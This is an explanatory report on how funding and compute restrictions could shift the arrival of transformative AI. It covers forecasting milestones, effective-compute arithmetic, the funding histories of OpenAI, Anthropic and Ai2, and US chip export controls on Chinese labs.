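# How limits on money and computing power would change the arrival date of transformative AI

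## What AI progress is made of, and what counts as a delay

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it. They need money, computer chips and research, and any of these can run short if investors pull back, chip factories fall behind demand, or governments decide to hold the technology back. Estimates of how much later transformative AI would then arrive range from a few weeks to several decades. Some of that spread comes from real disagreement about AI, but a good deal of it comes from people measuring different things.

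### Milestones and medians

Nobody will be able to name the day transformative AI arrived, just as historians cannot name the day the industrial revolution happened, so forecasters use narrower milestones. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Forecasters define AGI in different ways, and the definition greatly affects the predicted date. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. A more advanced milestone is superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually everything.

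The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, uses a finer set of milestones:

- The Automated Coder fully automates software engineering. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places it at the point where an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.
- The Superhuman AI Researcher fully automates AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, apply a similar test: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.
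- Top-expert-dominating AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Takeoff, the period from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, could be short or long. In the group's simulations, the later stretch from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence sometimes takes months, but sometimes progress stalls until more chips arrive.

A timeline is a forecast of when a milestone will arrive, usually given as a probability distribution. Its median is the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. In late 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The forecast therefore left a 10% chance of waiting almost sixty years or longer. A restriction may shift some parts of a distribution more than others. A shortage of new chip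 factories would hardly matter if the Automated Coder is a year away, but could add decades if it is thirty years away. A single figure for a delay is usually the shift in the median, which can hide a small effect if progress is fast and a very large one if it is slow.

### From money to better models

Money buys staff and chips. Compute means both the chips and the work they do, which is measured in operations (FLOP). A company can use its compute to run finished models for paying customers. It can also use it for research, which includes training new models, running experiments, and running the AI systems that now do part of the research. This second use is called research compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats safety research as a separate use, because a government might want to protect it with a compute floor, a rule requiring a company to use a minimum share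 of its compute for customers or safety work.

Serving customers uses chips that could go to research today, but the revenue pays for next year's chips. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and in August 2026 the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The group expects revenue growth to slow to about five- to sevenfold a year. Even so, a lab that runs short of money has fewer chips now, and its weaker models can then bring in less money to buy more.

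Experiments produce algorithmic progress, which is improvements in method that let a company reach the same capability with less training compute. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides this work into coding, which turns an idea into a runnable experiment, and "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Compute limits how many experiments a lab can run. This limit matters more as AI takes over the coding, because faster coding helps less and less when a lab's chips are all busy. A chip shortage could therefore slow progress more late in the process than early on.

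AI systems could get around this limit if they acquire research taste quickly enough. They would then get more out of each experiment, and progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. This hypothesised runaway is called a software-only singularity. But good ideas tend to become harder to find, so each further gain needs more research effort. It is unknown which effect is stronger, and this matters for every attempt to slow AI down by limiting hardware.

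Forecasters combine chips and methods into one measure, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's training compute grows fourfold each year and its methods become three times as efficient each year, so its effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If the Automated Coder needs 1,728 times the effective compute of today's models, it is three years away, since 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728. In general, the wait in years is the logarithm of the required increase divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If the company's training compute stops growing while its methods keep improving threefold a year, the wait becomes 6.8 years.

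That figure is too optimistic, because experiments need chips too. If the freeze also slowed the improvement in methods from threefold to twofold a year, the company would wait 10.8 years. Much of the argument about compute limits is about this second effect. In most of the AI Futures simulations, software contributes the majority of the progress toward AGI, but a limit on chips would slow that progress too if better software depends on large experiments. Researchers disagree about how strong that dependence is.

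A weakness of effective compute is that it depends on how capability is measured, since one method is three times as efficient as another if it reaches the same capability with a third of the compute. The AI Futures Project now reports the Epoch index on its website by default, partly for this reason, and considers it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as one number that determines what a model can do.

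### Four distinctions

#### One lab or the world

Transformative AI arrives when the first developer builds it, so a delay to one lab can be much longer than the delay in arrival. If the leading lab closed tomorrow, it would never build transformative AI, but a rival four months behind would build it about four months later, perhaps less, since the rival could hire the lab's staff and rent its chips. A lab in fifth place could be delayed by years without changing the arrival date.

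The gap between leader and follower is only a first estimate of the delay from stopping the leader, because followers copy. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese developers were about seven months behind American ones. A halt in the United States alone would delay the world by roughly that much if these companies advanced independently, but the group's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that they do not. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, and they would have worse algorithms and models to steal if American labs slowed down. If so, a national limit would delay the world by more than the gap between the two countries, though nobody has measured how much more.

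#### A lower level or slower growth

Losing a share of existing chips is different from adding new ones more slowly. The table continues the invented example, with methods still improving threefold a year.

| What happens to compute | Years to a milestone due in 3 | Years to a milestone due in 6 |
|---|---|---|
| It grows fourfold a year, as planned | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Three quarters of it disappears once, then growth resumes as planned | 3.6 | 6.6 |
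| It grows twofold a year | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| It stops growing | 6.8 | 13.6 |

Losing three quarters of the chips delays the milestone by less than seven months, whether it is near or far. Slower growth causes a longer delay, even though it looks less drastic, and that delay increases in proportion to how far away the milestone is. This is partly why two people who agree on how AI research works can still disagree about a limit on chip production if they have different dates in mind for the milestone.

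The numbers again leave out how having fewer chips would affect the search for better methods. A large cut in the level of research compute could slow that search for as long as the cut lasts. In that case, the cut would also have some of the same effect as slower growth.

#### A later start or a longer takeoff

*How to pace the US frontier* uses an example in which takeoff at full speed lasts a year and a half. A measure could make top-expert-dominating AI arrive one year late either by postponing the Automated Coder by a year without changing the length of takeoff, or by leaving the Automated Coder's date unchanged and stretching takeoff to two and a half years. The two measures differ in whether the extra year comes before or after AI stops needing human programmers.

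The AI Futures Project prefers to gain time late, when AI is more capable, because it thinks moving too fast is more dangerous then and such AI can help with safety research and governance. This preference shapes its proposals for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the advance of the most capable models, with or without a complete stop. A compute floor set at a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. A waiting period, which bars companies from using a new model to develop further models until a set time has passed, has less effect early and more later. An estimate of delay therefore has to name its milestone, because the same rule may barely delay the Automated Coder but delay superintelligence by years.

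#### A temporary delay or a lasting one

When a restriction ends, progress may resume from where it stopped, or it may catch up. Suppose that in the invented example a government bans all training and experiments for one year, while chip factories carry on as before. When the ban ends, the company has four times as many chips as it started with and can use them at once. It has lost a year of better methods, which is a factor of three. At twelvefold annual growth, it can make that up in a little over five months, so the twelve-month ban causes a delay of about five months.

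The unused capacity that builds up in this way is called an overhang. It can include idle chips, untried methods that researchers devise while they cannot train models, and training data that companies stockpile during a pause. A restriction that also stops chip factories leaves a smaller overhang, so more of the delay lasts.

### The dates without restrictions

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are the most convenient baseline for measuring a delay, because since August 2026 its members have made them on the condition that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They assume no regulation and no voluntary pause, but they allow for growth in investment, chip production and energy supply to slow on its own. The forecasts therefore already partly account for a moderate slump in funding.

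In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, a member of the group, gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, somewhat lower than the probabilities from the group's model. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues all moved to much earlier dates. They now all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Since their model has AI automating coding before it automates research, this puts the Automated Coder in 2027 at the latest. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. The methods they tried give dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

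These forecasts have been unstable. Between April and December 2025, the group moved its median for full coding automation three to five years later, mainly because it had improved its model and secondarily because of new evidence. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had moved his forecast earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the group's model for having 33 parameters, one of which could by itself move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls how quickly growth in the time horizon accelerates. The time horizon is METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's own model has eight parameters and predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development around 2032.

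The AI Futures Project has since answered part of the objection. It added two methods that don't rely on time horizons, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue, and found that all three methods gave similar dates. But the starting point is still uncertain by two decades, which is longer than most of the delays anyone proposes to measure. Comparing one model's results with and without a restriction is therefore safer than subtracting one group's date from another's.

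Other forecasters try to predict what will actually happen, including any restrictions. In July 2026, the community estimate on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, was November 2030 for the first general AI system and September 2027 for a "weakly general" one. Under the question's terms, a system counts only once someone has devised, tested and publicly announced it, so a model that a company kept to itself would not count. If the forecasters expect new laws or a collapse in investment, their dates already include the resulting delay, and adding it to those dates would count it twice.

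The same caution applies to the longest of the recent forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panel members forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, said 2047. Because the 2050 median assumes arrival before 2100, the experts' implied chance of arrival by 2050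 is only about 40%, half of the 80%.

The gap between this panel's forecasts and the AI Futures Project's comes mostly from different beliefs about the world rather than different definitions. Top-expert-dominating AI is a higher bar than the panel's AGI in most respects, yet Lifland and colleagues give it at least a one-in-three chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's experts give their AGI roughly a one-in-five chance by 2039.

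The record so far favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies had overestimated it only slightly. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. Eighteen months is a short test, though, and someone who predicts the next benchmark result correctly may still be wrong about when the last occupation will be automated.

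The choice of starting date also determines which restrictions can have any effect. If AI automates its own research in 2027, a limit on chip factories that takes effect in 2030 is too late to delay that milestone, and only measures that work within months could help. If the expert panel is right, the effects of the same limit have about twenty years to compound.

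## OpenAI and Anthropic: what labs founded on a mission could do with and without capital

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Within two years, a lack of money was limiting it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with a similar aim, but sold shares in it from the beginning. The two companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing. Their histories help show how far they could have got on donations, and whether the money changed when transformative AI will arrive or mainly who is likely to build it.

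### OpenAI on donations

When OpenAI launched, it announced that its backers had committed $1 billion. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others didn't give, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024). By March 2024 the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, or about 14% of the pledge in eight years. OpenAI had said at launch that it would spend only a tiny fraction of the money in its first few years, so the shortfall hardly mattered at first.

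Capital began to matter to OpenAI in 2017, when its researchers changed their minds about how much compute they needed. In June of that year Sutskever, who led the research, told Musk in an email that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly (OpenAI, 2024, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*). A large cluster of chips had previously only let a lab run many experiments at once. This was a modest advantage, so universities could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of graphics chips (GPUs), and Sutskever thought this had made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger.

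OpenAI had 600 GPUs. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI labs, had around 100,000 and that Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000. He asked for 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially and thought AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware.

OpenAI chose which emails to release while Musk was suing it over its move toward profit, so the selection probably favours OpenAI. But the two sides agree on the need for money. Musk also said, in a court filing that OpenAI quotes, that the founders began in 2017 to doubt that charity could pay for AGI.

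The founders negotiated that autumn over a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. The others refused, Musk suspended his donations, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and operations. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that potential backers had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". Musk left in February. OpenAI tried to raise $100 million that year and got just under $50 million, according to testimony in The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). In December, Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

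OpenAI had still done good work on donations. It had built a system that beat top players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and had trained GPT-1 and GPT-2, the earliest predecessors of the models behind ChatGPT. In the same month as Musk's warning, Altman thought OpenAI had enough money for about two more years, even if it grew aggressively. Donations could pay for its research in 2018, but not at the scale its own researchers expected to need next.

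### Investors and the compute they bought

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later, about seven times as much as donors ever gave. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion.

OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. In 2026 investors put in another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

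| Year | Main source of money | OpenAI's spending on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Donations | About $30 million |
| 2022 | Microsoft and other investors, with capped returns | About $0.4 billion, including data |
| 2024 | The same, after Microsoft's larger commitment of 2023 | About $7 billion |
| 2025 | Investors and revenue; caps removed in October | More than $15 billion |
| 2026 | Investors and revenue, including the $122 billion round | About $50 billion expected |

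The first and last figures come from Brockman's testimony in the Musk trial, which Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). The 2017 figure may be too high, since OpenAI's tax filing for that year listed only about $8 million of cloud computing. The 2022 figure comes from leaked financial documents, and the 2025 figure from reports that Epoch AI, a research institute, collected. For 2024, Epoch AI estimated about $5 billion for research and training and $2 billion for serving customers, using investor documents that included projections for the final quarter.

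If Brockman's two figures are right, spending grew about 1,700-fold in nine years, or a little more than doubled each year. Stan reported that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, including $19 billion on research and development, but took in $13 billion in revenue. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reported that the company's long-run compute target rose from $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July.

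### Anthropic's faster route

Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022. Most of the 2022 money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed later that year. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold a stake of roughly 8% in Anthropic in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. *Anthropic's S-1* also puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion.

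The rounds then grew quickly. Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a $61.5 billion valuation in early 2025 and $13 billion at $183 billion that September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025). By June 2026 it had raised another $65 billion at $965 billion (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest share listing on record. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) and Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) give the same total. The existing shareholders received about $2 billion of the proceeds. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and the chip manufacturer TSMC, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at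 the same price. Observer reports that Anthropic expected about $104.8 billion from the two sales after costs.

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. In 2025 it spent $7.33 billion, about three times as much as in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and estimates that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

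Epoch AI judged that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind" OpenAI in compute in 2025, but by autumn 2026 Anthropic was spending at a rate of $40 billion a year, not far below OpenAI's expected $50 billion. A single lab with willing investors can apparently close a large gap in about a year, partly because it can rent chips that already exist. SpaceX, for example, now rents some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. The world as a whole cannot increase its computing power so easily, because renting existing chips does not add to the total.

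Anthropic also did not have to earn the money first. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined how the company pays for data centres that cost far more than its profits, and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute at the largest labs.

### A lab that stayed a nonprofit

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is probably the closest existing match for an OpenAI that had never taken on investors. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up in 2014. It publishes its Olmo language models together with their training data and code. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded it $152 million over five years to build open models. That is about $30 million a year, the same figure Brockman gave for OpenAI's compute in 2017.

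Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025. The largest version has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and Ai2 trained it on about 6 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training this version took a little over 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, which came out nine months earlier, on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If those chips ran at about 40% of their top speed, they performed between 1 × 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁶ operations, about 100 to 500 times as many as Ai2 used for Olmo 3.

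The gap in time is harder to measure because it depends on the test. Ai2 reported that Olmo 3 scored about 77% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils. OpenAI had announced 74% for its o1 model 14 months earlier. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Olmo 3 scored 85%, one point below the score OpenAI had reported 32 months earlier for GPT-4. The labs don't run these tests in exactly the same way, so the comparison is rough, but it puts Ai2 between one and three years behind the frontier in late 2025.

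This is a short delay for a lab with one hundredth of the compute or less, partly because Ai2 trained Olmo on some text written by larger developers' models, including Alibaba's Qwen. According to Epoch AI, only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments and other preparation. A competitor that learns what worked can skip most of that preparation and repeat the result with a fraction of the compute. Ai2's record is therefore much better evidence of how late a small nonprofit is when richer companies go first than of how late it would be if they didn't exist.

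### How late a donations-only OpenAI would have been

The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a rough estimate of how slower compute growth would affect a lab that has to find its own methods. It assumes that a lab finds better methods by running experiments and that compute limits how many it can run. In the model, the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete, grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of the lab's compute for research and training. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. With human researchers added as a second input, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% rather than 50%.

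Applied to the past, the rule works as follows. OpenAI's compute budget for research and training rose from about $30 million in 2017 to $5 billion in 2024, or 2.1-fold a year. Suppose that a dollar also bought 35% more computing each year. OpenAI's compute then grew about 2.8-fold a year. A lab whose budget stayed at $30 million would have gained only the 35%. The two speeds compare as the logarithms of these growth rates:

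log 1.35 ÷ log 2.8 ≈ 0.29

The poorer lab would have advanced at 29% of OpenAI's actual speed. In seven years it would have made the progress that OpenAI made in two, so by 2024 it would have been five years behind. If donors had let it increase the budget tenfold, to $300 million, it would have been a little under three years behind. Starting from the $8 million in the tax filing would change either estimate by less than half a year.

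Outside estimates put the cost of GPT-3's final training run, in 2020, at about $5 million, and Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. If experiments and preparation made each project ten times as expensive as its final run, as in 2024, GPT-3 cost about $50 million in all and GPT-4 at least $1 billion. OpenAI raised nearly $50 million in donations in 2018. At that rate, it would have needed about one year's donations to pay for GPT-3 and at least twenty years' to pay for GPT-4.

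Without investors, OpenAI might have reached GPT-3 roughly on schedule and then fallen behind. If it had no other lab to copy, it could have been three to five years late by 2024, and the delay would still have been growing. If Google and others were publishing results and selling access to their models, Ai2's delay of one to three years is a better estimate. OpenAI's fame might have brought it more donations than Ai2 has received, but it would also have struggled to keep researchers whom Google could pay far more. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was already losing people, almost entirely because of pay.

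### Whether the world would have been late too

OpenAI's founders expected someone else to build AGI if they did not. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 message in which Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first".

Google had the means to develop large language models. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had more than 150 times as many GPUs as OpenAI in 2017. That same year, Google researchers published the transformer, the design used in nearly all large language models since. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, Google announced PaLM, a language model trained with about eight times the compute of GPT-3. So Google was already building much larger models before the investment boom began.

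But PaLM came two years after GPT-3 and used the approach that GPT-3 had made famous. Google also had a capable conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, but didn't open a chatbot based on it to the general public until after ChatGPT's success. Without OpenAI's money, large language models might have arrived some months to about two years later. The delay could have been longer, since Google might have taken more time to try such large models if OpenAI hadn't shown that they worked. A delay of five years or more for the whole field seems unlikely, given how much Google was already spending.

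Critics charge that OpenAI and Anthropic raised money in the name of safety and so brought dangerous AI closer. OpenAI set off the boom in generative AI when it released ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Bloomberg Law. OpenAI's success also led to more labs. Its former employees founded Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Each new competitor raised its own capital and gave the others a reason to hurry.

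Shortly after ChatGPT's release, some critics tried to estimate how much it had sped up the arrival of AGI. If it had added $10 billion to a few hundred billion dollars of AI investment, the total had risen by only 2% to 5%. But they argued that money aimed directly at AGI would speed it up several times as much per dollar as money for ordinary applications. They guessed that the release had brought AGI closer by somewhere between a few weeks and about four months. They made these guesses before most of the boom, and the sums involved have since become far larger.

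The usual reply is that rivals would have spent the money anyway. This reply is stronger if a lab's money only moves chips from one owner to another than if it adds to the world's stock. In the short run it mostly moves them, because factories can make only so many chips in a year. If OpenAI had bought fewer, Google, Meta or Microsoft would probably have bought more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips when the world had some 20 million, so removing all of OpenAI's chips would have cut the world's compute by less than a tenth. In the invented example of the previous section, where effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the field would make up that loss in about two weeks.

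Over several years the money does increase the supply of chips, because large orders persuade manufacturers to build factories, so the critics' case is much stronger over that period. If ChatGPT brought the whole boom forward by a year, the factories, power plants and data centres that followed also came up to a year early, and perhaps so did everything that depends on them. ChatGPT's effect on other companies' spending matters far more than anything OpenAI bought for itself. The boom would very likely have come without ChatGPT, given Google's own growth, but probably later, given Google's slowness with LaMDA. An acceleration of several months to two years is consistent with both facts, though no one has measured it.

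By 2026, a single lab's funding had less effect on when transformative AI would arrive than it had in 2019. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had about the same amount of compute, with three other labs also at the frontier. If investors had stopped funding OpenAI or Anthropic at that point, competitors only months behind would have continued the work. A loss of funding across the whole industry would affect the date more, because no richer rival could take over.

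### How far investors and the law let a lab slow down

Neither company has a legal duty to build AI as fast as possible. OpenAI's 2019 structure allowed its board to cancel all equity if safety required it, according to a 2022 message that OpenAI has published. The board never used that power, but it dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to move to Microsoft, investors pressed for Altman's return, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not make the decision last against the opposition of the staff and Microsoft, the company's main supplier of compute.

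Under the 2025 arrangement, the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that these directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that in May 2026 the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's challenge to OpenAI's turn to profit.

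Anthropic's managers have at least as much freedom. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' interests against "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Delaware law generally protects directors who strike this balance in an informed and disinterested way. Investors who bought shares in November have no say in running the company, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The founders control it through a special class of share. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, with the employees' support, the founders can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake that helps govern the company. If the founders wanted to postpone a model for a year, shareholders could not outvote them.

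They have said they would like the whole industry to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in September 2026 and wrote that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out most measures to slow down unless competitors adopt them too. The largest unilateral step so far was a six-week postponement of one training run, which is much shorter than a year or two.

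Anthropic's prospectus warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of the company's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so a lab that didn't improve its models for six months could lose customers to similar ones that cost much less.

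Meanwhile, Anthropic would still have to pay its bills. Since late 2025 it has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, regardless of how its business does. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026, or about six years at the pace of the third quarter. Investors also react quickly to slower growth. When Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 145% to 45%, its expected valuation had already dropped from $2 trillion in August to about $1.5 trillion. At the lower valuation, a company has to sell a stake a third larger to raise the same sum.

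Capital can also make it easier to wait. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash before the listing at $131 billion. With the $104.8 billion from the share sales, this would cover almost six years of compute at the third quarter's rate, even with no revenue. Anthropic can afford to delay a model by several months if its founders choose to. The long contracts make a delay of several years much harder, because the payments rest on the assumption that revenue will keep growing.

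OpenAI has less financial slack because it needs new money from investors to cover its losses. Even so, it held back a new model in September 2026 after poor results in safety tests, and Altman signalled that the company would delay its own share listing because of the growing risks. Its president, Brockman, expects the company to be ready to list in 2027.

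## Chinese labs under US chip export controls

In October 2022, the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic can still buy almost any chip they can pay for. The controls are the nearest thing to an experiment on how limiting compute affects AI progress, because no other deliberate restriction on compute has lasted as long or affected as many capable labs. American developers now have several times as much compute as Chinese ones, but by most estimates the Chinese developers are only four to eight months behind.

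### Four years of changing rules

The 2022 controls covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and the machines for making advanced chips. Nvidia designed slightly weaker versions for China, including the H800, and Chinese companies bought them until the US government banned those in October 2023. Nvidia then made an even weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 the US government also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, which made it harder for China to produce its own chips.

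The Trump administration then stopped H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and announced in December that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia still cannot sell China its newer Blackwell chips.

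In November 2026 the US government extended its controls to chips that Chinese companies use outside China. These companies had been renting chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which the rules generally allowed. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, a tiny fraction of what a leading lab uses. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule is too recent to have affected any of the measurements below.

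### The gap in compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

The ratio between developers is probably smaller, because Chinese companies also use chips abroad. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that rented foreign chips could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. Including them would lower the ratio to about five to one. Smuggling makes the ratio more uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

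The gap is wider for individual training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, though this figure is speculative. DeepSeek, one of China's leading labs, used 3.8 × 10²⁴ for a model it released the following month, about a seventeenth as many.

Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI also calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

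The controls explain only part of the gap. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls.

### The gap in months

Epoch AI uses its capabilities index to measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and finds how long ago the best American model's score was no higher, counting scores within one point as equal.

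The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, estimates their ability with a method from exam marking. CAISI (2026) ran 35 models on 16 sets of tasks, then used the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability at the same time. Some of the tasks are private, so developers can't train their models on them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same approach to a later Chinese model.

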